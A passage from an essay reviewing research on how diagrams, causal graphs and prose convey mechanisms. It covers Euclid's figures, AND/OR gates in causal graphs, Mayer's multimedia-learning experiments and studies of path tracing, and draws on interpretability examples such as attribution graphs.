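General claims are hard to draw for a related reason. A proof about all triangles comes with a drawing of one, and some features of that drawing are accidental. For example, a perpendicular dropped from one corner to the line through the opposite side may land on that side or beyond it, depending on the angles. In Euclid's proofs, the prose makes the figure general by limiting what the reader takes from it. According to the philosopher Ken Manders, whose analysis the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Euclid relies on a figure only for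 features that survive small changes in the drawing, such as one angle lying inside another, and uses the text to state or prove that two lengths are equal.

Such restrictions become unwieldy when they concern relations between things. Stenning and Oberlander imagine a chessboard diagram in which a pawn's position indicates only which half of the board it is on. This works for a single pawn, but with a second piece the drawing also shows which one is nearer the edge, and the reader has to know to ignore this. With more pieces, the list of things to ignore grows until it is no simpler than a written list of the known facts.

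Lemon and Pratt (1997), in *Logical and Diagrammatic Reasoning*, object that limited abstraction cannot fully explain how well diagrams work, because some possible situations have no diagram. Suppose students can take exams in algebra, biology, chemistry and divinity, and that for any three of these subjects, some student takes all three. It doesn't follow that some student takes all four. But if someone draws each subject as a circle, or any other shape without dents or holes, and makes every group of three overlap, all four shapes will overlap too. The diagram then leads the reader to conclude, wrongly, that some student must take all four subjects.

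Causal graphs are safer in this respect. If five nodes have a line between every pair, at least two of the lines must cross on the page. But a crossing has no meaning in a causal graph, so it adds clutter without introducing a false claim.

### The same arrows with different rules

Causal graphs have a different gap. They show which causes affect a node but not how the causes combine. VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs*, give the standard definition, in which every node has an equation of the form

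*X* = *f*(parents of *X*, *ε*).

The parents are the nodes with arrows into *X*, and *ε* stands for chance and anything else that affects *X* alone. The arrows identify the parents but do not specify the function *f*, so the drawing determines too little, which is the reverse of specificity.

Suppose arrows run from A₁ and A₂ to B. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three rules B might follow. Under AND, B is active only if both causes are present. Under OR, either is enough. Under ADDER, each cause contributes its own amount, here 1 unit. These rules make different predictions about B, but the graph is the same for all three.

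| Causes present | B under AND | B under OR | B under ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ and A₂ | active | active | 2 |
| A₁ only | inactive | active | 1 |
| A₂ only | inactive | active | 1 |
| neither | inactive | inactive | 0 |

A reader cannot tell from the arrows what happens without A₂. There are also more possibilities than these three. If every variable is either on or off, ten different rules make B depend on both causes.

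In the Dallas graph, arrows run from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that suppressing "capital" weakened "say Austin". This counts against OR, because suppressing "capital" should have made little difference if either group were enough on its own. The result doesn't distinguish ADDER from a graded version of AND. The prose version of the mechanism has the same gap, since it says only that the "Texas" features act "together with" the "capital" features. A writer who notices the gap can easily close it by adding "only if both are active".

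For two causes, the best repair is a new symbol, such as a small "and" or "or" where the arrows meet, because readers will see it just when they need it. An equation is better for sums with different weights, and for longer rules such as

D = (E₁ and E₂) or (E₃ and E₄).

VanderWeele and Robins show how to draw this rule. They add the nodes "E₁ and E₂" and "E₃ and E₄", run an arrow from each to D, and put an ellipse around both nodes to show that D occurs exactly when at least one of them does. A bar over a cause's name means that the cause is absent. The drawing grows from five nodes and four arrows to seven nodes and six arrows. This method works only for causes and effects that either happen or don't, and only if the person drawing the diagram knows a complete set of combinations of causes sufficient for the effect.

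The rule can matter even when nobody intervenes. VanderWeele and Robins describe a study of 300 pairs of obese siblings, in which researchers asked whether manic-depressive disorder and binge eating disorder have a common familial cause. Among pairs where the first sibling had manic-depressive disorder, binge eating in that sibling was correlated with manic-depressive disorder in the second. But the causal graph allowed for this correlation whether or not there was a common familial cause, so the finding could not answer the question.

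VanderWeele and Robins then assumed that the genetic and environmental causes never prevent either disorder, and that no mechanism for manic-depressive disorder requires both kinds of cause together. These assumptions are about the rule and don't change any arrow in the graph, but they imply that the correlation would be zero or negative if there were no common familial cause. The correlation was positive, so if the assumptions were right, there was a common familial cause.

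### Choosing a repair

The chessboard example suggests that a symbol works well for a fact about one node or arrow, but that facts about how several parts relate usually need words or an equation.

Inhibition concerns a single arrow, so the best way to add it to a diagram is with a new symbol, such as a dotted arrow, a blunt end or a minus sign. The symbol is enough to show that one part suppresses another, but it doesn't show how strongly. If a cause contributes 3 units, an inhibitor that subtracts 1 leaves 2, while one that works as a veto leaves 0. An equation makes this difference clear.

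Backup paths are harder to show in a diagram, partly because researchers can miss them. Suppose either of two paths is enough to produce an answer. Researchers who disable the first path see no change, so they drop it from the circuit. With that path gone, disabling the second does change the answer, so they keep it. Their graph has one path where the model has two, and which one they keep depends on the order of testing.

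Chen and colleagues looked for such cases in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using prompts that the model has to complete with a name. In one, Mary and John go to the store, and the sentence breaks off just before it names the person who got a drink from John. The researchers combined two tests. In the first, they ran the model on the normal prompt but replaced a connection's activity with its activity on an altered prompt. In the second, they ran the altered prompt and restored the connection's normal activity. The replacement test finds every connection in an AND gate but can miss some in an OR gate, while the restoration test does the opposite. They compared the results to sort the connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates.

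They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect. For AND gates, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from components that did the same job, as expected of backups. The three definitions do not cover inhibition, so they are not a complete list of the ways causes combine.

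The best way to make clear that a diagram's second path is a backup is to add a sentence such as "either path is enough on its own". A reader looking at the point where two paths split can easily miss an "or" where they meet, which may be several steps later. In the Dallas graph, an extra arrow from "Dallas" to "say Austin" would show a shortcut, but not whether the model could answer correctly with the shortcut alone.

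A caption can also explain what a missing arrow means. In a strict causal graph, it rules out direct influence, but in a graph that researchers have pruned, it may mean only that the influence was too weak to include or that they missed it. Marking every absent link would be impractical, since even 22 nodes form 231 pairs. A writer can instead name an absence that matters and give the evidence, for example that suppressing "capital" left the "Texas" features largely unchanged.

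The best way to express uncertainty depends on what is uncertain. A range beside an arrow can show that the link's strength is between 0.2 and 0.6, and a dashed arrow can show that the link may not exist. But three dashed arrows leave eight possible graphs, including one with none of the links. If at least one link must be real, a reader cannot tell that from the dashes, so a sentence should state it. If only two or three complete mechanisms are possible, drawing them side by side may work better, as Bauer and Johnson-Laird's second experiment suggests.

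An attribution graph shows what happened on one prompt, just as a drawing of a triangle shows one particular triangle. Researchers can make the graph more general by replacing the names with variables, so that "city" leads to "state" and "state" leads to "say capital". This conveys the pattern well, but readers may assume that the pattern always holds. A sentence is better for general claims because it can state how widely they apply. For example, a graph of the general pattern would not show that Patel and colleagues failed to find the intermediate features on three of their 100 prompts.

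## Do diagrams help people learn how physical systems work?

Bauer and Johnson-Laird's participants could look at their diagrams while they answered. But someone who wants to understand a machine usually studies an explanation first and later has to use it from memory. Richard Mayer's laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran the best-known experiments on this kind of learning from the late 1980s, using short explanations of bicycle pumps, car brakes and lightning.

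Mayer (1997), in *Multimedia Learning*, starts from a case in which prose fails to teach. A student who knows little about the weather reads every word of a 600-word passage that sets out the whole chain of causes behind lightning. A few minutes later, the student tries to answer a question that requires reasoning from the passage, and does no better than a similar student who never read it.

### Pumps, brakes and generators

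A bicycle pump is a good test case because its mechanism has few steps. Pulling up the handle raises the piston, opens the inlet valve and closes the outlet valve, so air enters the bottom of the cylinder. Pushing the handle down closes the inlet valve and opens the outlet valve, and the piston forces the air out through the hose.

In *When Is an Illustration Worth Ten Thousand Words?*, Mayer and Gallini (1990) gave college students one of four versions of a passage about a device. One version had no illustrations. The "parts" version had drawings with a label on each part, and the "steps" version had drawings with a label on each major action. The "parts-and-steps" version had both sets of labels, on drawings that showed the device in each of its states (for the pump, with the handle up and with the handle down). The three experiments used passages on brakes (750 words), pumps (750 words)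 and electrical generators (2,000 words).

In one transfer question, students had to say what could have gone wrong if someone works the handle several times and no air comes out. Acceptable answers included a hole in the cylinder or a stuck valve, but not "the pump is broken." In another, they had to suggest how to make a pump more reliable. Acceptable answers included airtight seals or a backup system, but not "better materials." A student's score was the number of acceptable answers.

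Only the parts-and-steps illustrations consistently helped. Students who had them recalled more conceptual information and did better on the transfer questions, but were no better at remembering the exact wording. Mayer reports that among students who knew little about machines, those with illustrations gave 87 per cent more acceptable answers about brakes than those with text alone, 69 per cent more about pumps and 52 per cent more about generators. Students who already knew a lot about machines gained only 8 to 15 per cent.

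Averaged over the different tests and all three experiments, the illustrated passages had a large advantage (*g* = 0.86). But each group had only about 14 students, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from 0.09 (barely noticeable) to 1.64 (enormous).

The experiments also do not show which feature of the successful drawings mattered. The parts-and-steps version differed from the others in its labels and the number of states it showed. Heiser and Tversky (2006) add in *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams* that the steps drawings contained arrows and extra explanatory text, so comparing the versions cannot isolate what the drawing itself contributed.

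Animations gave similar results. In *Animations Need Narrations*, Mayer and Anderson (1991) showed students with little mechanical knowledge a 30-second animation of a pump while a recorded voice described each action. In the follow-up experiment, some students got both the animation and the narration, others got only one of the two, and a control group got no lesson. The students who got both did better on the transfer questions than any other group. This is one of the few experiments here that included people who saw only the pictures. Mayer concludes from his laboratory's work that pictures alone, moving or still, do not lead to good problem solving.

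Mayer and Anderson repeated the work in 1992 with pumps and brakes. *Effects Of Animation and Narration*, a later study of the same question, reports that students who had no lesson remembered less than everyone else, but the groups that had a lesson did not differ significantly from one another in retention. But on transfer, the median gain from narrated animation over narration alone was 97 per cent across Mayer and Anderson's three comparisons.

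The retention result may be partly due to an easy test. The pump narration is only two sentences long and students heard it three times, so most could probably remember it with or without pictures. A harder memory test might have shown a difference.

Mayer's 1997 review combines these three comparisons with five comparisons of illustrated and plain text. The gains in transfer range from 52 to 110 per cent, with a median of 78 per cent. Where the data allowed, Mayer counted only students who had little prior knowledge and were good at tasks such as imagining an object rotating. He expected these students to benefit most, so the median is too high for readers in general.

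Percentage gains are also hard to interpret without the underlying scores. A 75 per cent gain could mean going from 2 acceptable answers to 3.5, or from 8 to 14. *Research Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction* (Mayer, 2023) instead reports a median effect size (*d*) of 1.35 on transfer tests across 13 comparisons of words and graphics with words alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student who had words and graphics would outscore a random student who had only words about 83 per cent of the time.

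### Why pictures might help transfer more than memory

Mayer's explanation starts with the psychologist Allan Paivio's dual coding theory, in which people process words and images in separate systems. Each system can hold only a little at once, and the learner has to select, organise and integrate material within those limits.

Someone learning about the pump selects words such as "handle", "piston" and "inlet valve", and the matching shapes in the drawing. The learner then organises each set into a chain of causes. The verbal chain is "the handle goes up, so the piston goes up, so the inlet valve opens", and the visual chain is a series of changes, each causing the next. Finally, the learner integrates the two chains by matching the word "piston" to the disc that slides in the cylinder, and "the inlet valve opens" to the movement of a flap. To make these matches, the learner must hold the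 words and the corresponding image in working memory at the same time.

This theory explains why a reader might learn more from words and pictures together than from either alone. It doesn't rank the two formats, so it addresses a different question from Larkin and Simon's.

It also predicts that pictures will help more with transfer than with retention. To explain why no air comes out of a pump, for example, a student has to imagine a stuck valve and trace its effects through the rest of the pump. A learner with an organised mental model of the pump can do this by running the model. Learners may even remember the exact wording less well, because they reorganise the material instead of storing the original sentences.

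Mayer (1989), in *Models for Understanding*, tests this prediction on earlier experiments from the same laboratory. In one, students listened to a 640-word lecture on radar. Some first had one minute to look at a sheet with five labelled drawings, which showed a pulse leaving an antenna, bouncing off an object and returning, and then its travel time being measured and converted into a distance. Those students recalled 57 per cent more of the conceptual information than the others and gave 83 per cent more correct answers on the transfer test, but their memory for the exact wording was 14 per cent worse.

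The other experiments fit the prediction less well. When students read a passage about density, a sheet of diagrams and definitions increased recall of conceptual information by 144 per cent and transfer by only 45 per cent, while memory for the wording fell by 26 per cent. Transfer therefore clearly improves more than retention only if "retention" means remembering the wording, since recall of the ideas can improve more than transfer does.

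The sheet in the radar experiment only repeated information from the lecture, which helps answer the objection that people learn more from an illustrated text because the illustration tells them more. However, the students who saw the sheet also had an extra minute of study and a preview of the five steps. A written list of the same steps might have worked equally well, and Mayer's definition of a "conceptual model" allows for words, diagrams or both.

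The lightning experiments come closer to holding information constant. Every student got the same 600-word text and five pictures. One group saw each picture beside the relevant paragraph, with captions copied from the text, while the other got the text first and the pictures, without captions, on a separate page afterwards. In three experiments, the students who saw the text and pictures together gave 70 to 81 per cent more acceptable answers on the transfer test, even though the others had more time. Having the information was not enough, as Mayer's account of integration implies. The captions repeated some of the words, however, so the materials were not perfectly matched.

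Menendez (2026), in *Learning With Diagrams and Visualizations*, raises a more basic problem with the theory, which says that learners select the relevant parts of a picture but not how they know which parts are relevant. The theory's design principles also leave out how the parts are arranged in space. These omissions are minor for a pump with six parts but matter more for an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes, where much of the reader's work is deciding what to look at. Larkin and Simon's analysis of search is more useful for such graphs.

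### Getting from the parts to how they work

A drawing of a machine directly shows its structure (what the parts are and where they sit) but not its function (what the parts do and in what order). Heiser and Tversky argue that static diagrams are well suited to showing structure because positions on paper can stand for positions in the machine. Movement, force and changes of state are harder to draw.

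In a 1993 study, Mary Hegarty and Marcel Just taught people about a pulley system with a text, a diagram or both. Either one alone was enough for people to understand how the ropes and pulleys were arranged, but they needed both to understand how the system moved. The groups were small, with about 16 people each, though the difference between text with a diagram and text alone was large (*g* = 0.97). Hegarty and Just also tracked readers' eyes and found that they alternated between the text and the diagram. This is consistent with Mayer's idea that people match words to parts of the picture as they read, although eye movements show only where someone is looking, not what connection they are making.

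Drawings can show function if they contain arrows. Heiser and Tversky gave 67 Stanford students a diagram of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system and asked them to write a description of it. About half the diagrams had arrows showing the order of operations, and the rest were identical but had no arrows. Two coders, who did not know which diagram each student had seen, divided the descriptions into single statements and classified each one. For example, "The liquid brake fluid travels down the tube" contains one statement about structure (the fluid is liquid) and one about function (it travels down the tube).

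| Diagram | Statements about function, on average | Statements about structure, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Without arrows | 1.26 | 1.65 |
| With arrows | 2.24 | 0.52 |

The arrows changed how people interpreted the diagram. Students who saw them wrote about what the machine does, using verbs such as "push" and "lift", while those who saw no arrows wrote more about how the parts are arranged.

In a second experiment, Heiser and Tversky found the same link in reverse. They gave other students a written description of a device and asked them to draw it. When the text described how the device works, 62 of 93 students added arrows showing the direction of operation, compared with 16 of 103 when it described only the parts and their arrangement. Nobody had told the students to use arrows, so people evidently share a convention about what arrows are for.

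Neither experiment tested whether arrows help people learn. In the first, students could look at the diagram as they wrote, and the coders did not score whether the descriptions were correct. Because arrows can have several meanings, readers can recognize from them that a diagram is about function and still misunderstand what one part does to the next.

### Smaller effects in a wider range of studies

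Mayer's effects are much larger than the average in this field. Across 39 studies published between 1985 and 2018, with 2,103 participants, people who read a text with graphics understood it better than people who read only the text, by an average of *g* = 0.39. This means a randomly chosen reader from the graphics group would outscore one from the text group about 61 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Results ranged from −0.23, slightly in favour of plain text, to 1.24, in an experiment from Mayer's laboratory. Researchers tend not to publish disappointing results, and correcting for studies that may be missing for this reason lowers the average to 0.28.

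A larger and more recent analysis, *Effects of Adding Illustrations to Texts on Students' Science Achievement* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found an even smaller effect. It combined 121 results from 63 studies of 7,621 students, spanning five decades. The average effect was *g* = 0.232 (confidence interval 0.166 to 0.298), or about 57 per cent on the same scale. Illustrations helped modestly, and a typical reader of a typical illustrated text could easily miss the benefit.

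Some of the gap between these averages and Mayer's 1.35 comes from differences in participants, materials and tests. Mayer's college students read short explanations of causes and effects, with illustrations made for that text, and then answered open-ended questions. The pooled studies also include children, stories, photographs and true-or-false questions. In the 39 studies, the average effect was 0.67 when people wrote or spoke short answers and 0.22 when they took multiple-choice or true-or-false tests.

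Lei and colleagues found much the same pattern. Illustrations helped more when they were flow diagrams or pictorial diagrams, when the text explained cause and effect or compared things, and when tests measured understanding or transfer. They also helped older students more. These conditions are closer to explaining a mechanism to an adult. A diagram of a pump should help more than the overall average of 0.232 suggests, because that average includes many illustrations that do not explain how anything works.

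The effect of the type of diagram is less certain than the effect of the type of test. In the 39 studies, pictorial diagrams had an average effect of 0.63, compared with 0.35 for flow diagrams and 0.37 for ordinary pictures, but these differences were not significant once the analysis took account of the readers' ages and the kind of test. Researchers who study pictorial diagrams may be more likely to use college students and open-ended questions, as Mayer did.

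Hendrick's *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?* reports that a recent meta-analysis of Mayer's own experiments from 1990 to 2022 found an average effect of *g* = 0.37. This average is not directly comparable with the 1.35 because it covers many design choices, such as removing irrelevant details or using a conversational tone, and an experiment on tone may compare two lessons that both have pictures. It also covers virtual reality, which had no significant effect overall. Text with diagrams was the most reliable combination.

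Mayer's theory leads one to expect an advantage for transfer in particular, but in Hendrick's account, text with diagrams helped consistently with facts and inferences as well as transfer. Lei and colleagues, however, find larger effects on tests of understanding and transfer. On balance, the prediction has reasonable support, but diagrams also seem to help people remember facts.

Pictures can also affect confidence. In *Multimedia Effect in Problem Solving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied illustrations that accompany problems people have to solve, rather than lessons. The illustrations improved accuracy by *g* = 0.32 but raised people's certainty about their answers by 0.74. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of results, but it is a reason not to rely on readers who say that a diagram made everything clear.

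### Is it the diagram or the extra information?

Nearly all of these experiments compare a text with the same text plus a diagram. This comparison suits a textbook editor deciding whether to pay for an illustration to accompany a finished passage, and the answer is usually yes. It doesn't test whether the illustration could replace the passage. For the Dallas circuit, such an experiment would test whether to add the four-node graph to the two sentences, but it would provide little evidence about which to keep if there were room for only one.

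Because a diagram is specific, adding one also tends to add facts. A drawing of the pump shows the cylinder's width, the outlet valve's position and the piston's shape, none of which the spoken explanation mentions. Some of those details are useless, but a student who can see where the outlet valve is may find it easier to work out what happens when it sticks. Menendez points out that additional relevant information generally helps people learn, whatever form it takes, so the benefit of a diagram might come from the extra information.

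The solution would be to give the text-only group the same extra information in words. Menendez says few researchers have done this and it would be hard to do, since a drawing contains so many sizes and spatial relations that a complete description would be very long. If people who read such a description did worse, the cause could be the effort of reading it rather than the lack of a picture. That effort is arguably part of why prose is worse for spatial information, so an experimenter would have to decide whether to count it as a disadvantage of prose.

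Menendez describes a 2015 study in which undergraduates learned about pulleys from a text alone or from a text with a visualisation. Those who had the visualisation remembered more and understood the pulleys better, both immediately and two weeks later. This is good evidence that the benefit lasts, but here too it could come from extra information in the visualisation.

Heiser and Tversky's *Diagrams and Descriptions in Acquiring Complex Systems* (2002) reports one of the rare experiments that directly compared a diagram with prose. The researchers randomly assigned 147 Stanford students to study a bicycle pump or a car brake in one of four forms: a structural text, a functional text, a diagram with arrows, or a diagram without arrows. The structural text gave the parts and their positions, and mentioned which parts could move. The functional text described what happens when the device operates,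 for example that the brake fluid puts pressure on the small pistons, which push outward. The diagrams came with no explanatory text.

After going through the material four times, the students judged 16 statements true or false. Half were about structure, such as "The small pistons are adjacent to the brake shoes," and half were about function, such as "The pistons put pressure on the brake shoes." On the eight structural statements, students who had studied a diagram made an average of 1.76 errors and those who had studied a text made 2.28, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups differed more clearly on the functional statements.

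| Material studied | Errors on the 8 functional statements, on average |
|---|---|
| Structural text | 3.0 |
| Diagram without arrows | 1.87 |
| Diagram with arrows | 1.75 |
| Functional text | 1.71 |

Someone who guessed every answer would make four errors on average, so the readers of the structural text had learned little about how the device works. The plain diagram also showed only structure, yet the students who saw it made 1.13 fewer errors, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. This is the best support here for the idea that people can draw inferences about a mechanism more easily from a diagram than from prose, but it is not conclusive, because Heiser and Tversky did not establish that the structural text and the diagram contained the same information.

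When the prose described what the parts do, its readers did as well as the students who saw either diagram. A drawing of a brake will probably work better than prose that lists where the parts are, but it may not work better than prose that explains which parts push on which.

Adding arrows hardly changed the number of errors, even though it strongly affected how people described the diagrams. Perhaps most of these students could already work out the function from the drawing and only needed arrows as a cue to write about it. The questions may also have been too simple to reveal a benefit. Students had to judge whether a statement about the device was true, not predict what would happen if a part failed, so the questions were less demanding than Mayer's transfer questions.

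The test may have put the diagrams at a slight disadvantage, because all the statements were in words. Students took an average of 5.1 seconds to judge a structural statement after studying a diagram and 4.2 seconds after studying a text. Heiser and Tversky suggest that students spent the extra time translating a remembered picture into language. A test that asked people to point to the faulty part might have favoured the diagrams.

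Results also varied with how students rated their own mechanical ability. After studying a diagram, those who rated it high made an average of 1.1 errors on the functional statements, while those who rated it low made 3.0. Adding arrows did not close that gap. The functional text was the only one of the four versions from which the less mechanical students learned how the device works as well as the other students did.

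## Do causal graphs improve reasoning about causes and counterfactuals?

Drawings of brakes and pumps look like the devices they explain, but causal graphs made of boxes and arrows don't resemble their subjects. How much such a graph helps may depend on what the reader has to do with it. A reader of the Dallas graph might have to:

- recall a link, such as the one from "Dallas" to "Texas"
- trace a path, by finding every route from "Dallas" to "say Austin"
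- predict an intervention, such as what the model will answer if someone suppresses the "Texas" features
- answer a counterfactual, such as whether the model, having answered "Austin" on one occasion, would still have done so if the "Texas" features had been inactive that time

### Recalling links

In *The effect of causal diagrams on text learning*, McCrudden, Schraw and colleagues (2007) had people read a science text about how space travel affects the body. Some also had a diagram of the text's five causal sequences, such as the one from weightlessness through bone changes to kidney stones. Both groups remembered the main ideas about equally well, but the readers with the diagram understood the causal sequences better, even when everyone had the same amount of time.

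A reader can remember "space travel can cause kidney stones" as a single fact, but explaining how it happens requires connecting several statements that may not appear together in the text. McCrudden and colleagues therefore proposed the *causal explication hypothesis*, that a causal diagram helps by making explicit the causal structure that the text leaves implicit.

In their second experiment, people studied either the diagram alone or the text alone, and the groups did not differ on main ideas or causal sequences. So people could learn the sequences from the diagram alone, but no better than from the text.

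The 2007 version of the hypothesis is about showing causes visually, but a later study casts doubt on whether the visual format matters. In two experiments in *The use of adjunct displays to facilitate comprehension of causal relationships* (McCrudden, Schraw and Lehman, 2009), people read a text and then studied a causal diagram, studied a list of the causal steps, or reread the text. Those who studied the diagram or the list recalled more steps than those who reread, and did better on transfer problems and on questions about indirect links, where A causes B and B causes C. Mason's *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality* (2013) reports that the diagram and the list were about equally useful.

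A list has almost no spatial layout. If it works as well as a diagram, the gain probably comes from someone having picked out the causes and put them in order, which a writer can also do in prose. But the sequences in this study were simple chains, which are the easiest case for a list. Each step in a chain has one cause before it and one effect after it, so a list can put every cause right next to its effect, which it can't do once a mechanism branches. McCrudden and colleagues expected that the results might differ for more complex mechanisms.

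Verbrugge, Stas and Jaspaert (2017), in *Text, images and diagrams as information providers*, translated the space-travel materials into Dutch and gave them to 91 secondary-school pupils aged about 17. One group got the text alone, one got the causal diagram alone, one got both, and one got the text with six pictures, each illustrating a step or a danger. Later, the pupils had to list as many of the steps behind each risk as they could remember.

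| Material | Study time | Causal steps recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Text and pictures | 8 minutes | 33% |
| Text only | 8 minutes | 34% |
| Text and diagram | 8 minutes | 39% |
| Diagram only | 4 minutes | 52% |

The pupils with only the diagram remembered the most, in half the time. As in 2007, the groups did not differ significantly in memory for main ideas. The diagram helped only with the harder sequences. All four groups did about equally well on the easiest one, which was about muscle loss.

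The diagram contained only material that was on the test, while the 1,171-word text also contained secondary information, so this result isn't clear evidence that diagrams work better. Pupils with the text had to work out which parts mattered, and a short list of the steps might have spared them that work just as well. Pupils who had both the text and the diagram recalled less than those who had only the diagram (an example of the redundancy effect), so they evidently didn't ignore the text. The statistical evidence for this difference is weaker than reported, because Verbrugge and colleagues print a *p*-value of 0.0015, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.03.

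There is good evidence that setting out the causal steps explicitly helps recall. There is little evidence that boxes and arrows help more than an equally short list, at least for causal chains.

### Tracing a path

Branching mechanisms are a better test of layout. In *Identifying causal pathways with and without diagrams*, Corter, Mason and colleagues (2011) recruited 172 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They gave participants nine causal links among five variables: H affects C, R and S; S affects C, R and M; C affects M and R; and M affects R. Participants had to write down every way H could influence R.

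There are seven:

- H → R
- H → C → R
- H → S → R
- H → C → M → R
- H → S → C → R
- H → S → M → R
- H → S → C → M → R

One group saw the links as a graph, and the other two as short sentences, either running across the page or stacked in a column.

| Format | Found all the paths | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 50% | 381 seconds |
| Sentences across the page | 43% | 510 seconds |
| Sentences in a column | 24% | 518 seconds |

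The graph group did significantly better than the two text groups combined. The seven-point gap between the graph group and the group that read sentences written across the page could easily be due to chance, since each group had fewer than 61 people.

People's usual mistake was to miss a path, especially a long one. They rarely wrote down a path that didn't exist. They found the one-arrow path 98 per cent of the time and the four-arrow path only 54 per cent. The graph's advantage was 2 percentage points for the shortest path and 17 for the longest. This is roughly what Larkin and Simon's account of search predicts, because every extra arrow means another search through the sentences.

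A second experiment, with 212 new people, six variables and ten links, gave similar results. The share of people who found every path was 39 or 42 per cent with text, depending on the layout, and 52 per cent with a graph that ran from left to right. This time the advantage did not grow steadily with path length. It was 9 points for paths with three arrows and 4 for paths with four.

Another group in this experiment had a graph that ran from right to left. In this group, 62 per cent found every path, and they took 621 seconds on average, compared with 356 for the left-to-right version. The difference in accuracy was not significant, but the difference in time suggests that a graph's direction can slow readers down even though it has no causal meaning.

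Corter and colleagues argue that their experiments underestimate the benefit of graphs. Between 27 and 31 per cent of the participants given text drew their own diagrams. The sentences were also in an almost ideal order that few writers would use, grouped by cause and arranged so that a reader could build any path in one pass down the list.

Mason extended this work in five experiments, again with paid participants online. Each used ten links among six or eight variables. People had to list the paths between two variables, the causes of one variable and the effects of another. In some experiments, they also had to explain a correlation. The graph or text stayed on the screen throughout. The table shows the average number of questions people answered completely correctly. For the second and third experiments, it includes only people who saw ordinary sentences or ordinary arrows.

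| Experiment | People | Questions | Text | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with letters as variables | 82 | 4 | 1.73 | 2.64 |
| 1, with familiar variables | 78 | 4 | 1.62 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 93 | 4 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 3 | 51 | 3 | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 215 | 3 | 1.49 | 2.01 |
| 5 | 215 | 3 | 1.12 | 1.77 |

Participants did better with the graph in every row of the table but one. In the first experiment, half the participants saw a causal structure whose variables were letters, and the other half saw the same structure with variables about war veterans, such as combat duration, injury, smoking and premature death. The graph helped a good deal when the variables were letters, but not at all when they were about veterans.

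Some of this was confusion about one question. Because of a programming error, the question about effects always came right after the similar question about causes, and 18 people with the veterans graph answered it as if it were about causes again. But the pattern remained when Mason left that question out. On the other questions, people with the veterans graph rarely gave wrong answers but listed fewer right ones. Mason suggests that familiar content made the graph look easy, so people studied it less carefully. No experiment tested this explanation. All the other experiments used letters as variables, so the evidence for graphs in this series comes almost entirely from variables that mean nothing to the reader.

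The second and third experiments showed that the arrowhead matters a great deal in graphs. In the second, some people saw graphs that had the word "affects" in the middle of a plain line instead of an arrowhead. They answered only 33% of the four questions correctly, far fewer than people with text. They tended to read the links as running both ways, so that "C affects R" also meant that R affects C. For the third experiment, Mason moved the word to the end of the line and admitted only people who had shown in a short test that they knew the links ran one way. Scores rose to about the same level as with text, but some people still made the same mistake. In text, using words or arrows for the links made little difference.

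The fifth experiment suggests that graphs help most with following a path. Mason also gave partial credit, with 1 for a complete and correct answer. On the path question, people with the graph averaged 0.72 and people with text averaged 0.51. The median time was 50 seconds with the graph and 99 seconds with text. When people only had to list causes or effects, the scores were much closer: 0.77 with the graph and about 0.71 with text.

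Graphs did not help people explain a correlation. In the fourth experiment, Mason asked why two variables might rise and fall together. The answer was that a third variable affects both. Of the people with a graph, 45 per cent gave this explanation, about the same as the 42 per cent of those with text. When one of the two variables also affected the other directly, 32 per cent of people found the common cause, compared with 58 per cent when there was no direct link. Apparently many people stopped looking once they had one explanation.

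The two arrows from the common cause were next to each other in the graph, so the problem can't have been search. Readers had to know that a common cause produces a correlation, and the arrows don't show that. Many who did find the common cause also wrongly thought that two variables would be correlated because they have a common effect. This result fits well with Larkin and Simon's view that the rules of inference are in the reader's memory.

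All these people could look at the graph while they answered, so the experiments show how a graph works as an aid, not what people learn from it. Mason describes research by Easterday, Aleven and Scheines that tested both. Students worked on a public policy problem using a text alone, a text with a ready-made diagram, or a text from which they constructed their own diagram. Those with the ready-made diagram did best. All the students then worked on a related problem using only a text. Those who had constructed a diagram did best, followed by those who had been given one, and then those who had used only text.

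A ready-made graph is therefore better for someone who needs an answer now, but constructing one may be better practice for later problems. Students who construct a graph have to decide which causal claims the text makes, and this may be the skill that transferred. The comparison with text alone is less reliable because, as Mason points out, the text group had less information than the others.

### Choosing an intervention

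*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether causal information improves everyday decisions. In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The options were walking for 30 minutes every weekend, eating a healthy diet, avoiding friends, and watching less television. The researchers counted diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight change.

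Of the people who saw only the question, 88.8 per cent chose diet, compared with 82.7 per cent of those who also saw a text about the causes of weight gain and 80.1 per cent of those who saw the same information as a graph. The two groups given causal information did significantly worse than the group without it, and did not differ significantly from each other.

The second experiment was about a man with type 2 diabetes who wanted to avoid insulin injections. People without the disease (including some who cared for someone with diabetes) chose the best option 69.9 per cent of the time without a graph and 86.6 per cent of the time with one. Among people with type 2 diabetes, 8 of 13 chose it without the graph and 5 of 10 with it. In groups this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

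In the third experiment, which used the same two questions, causal graphs also affected confidence. On the weight question, the share of people very confident in their answer fell from 82.6 per cent without a graph to 69.5 per cent with one. On the diabetes question, among people without the disease, that share rose from 41.7 to 68.8 per cent. Accuracy moved in the same directions as before.

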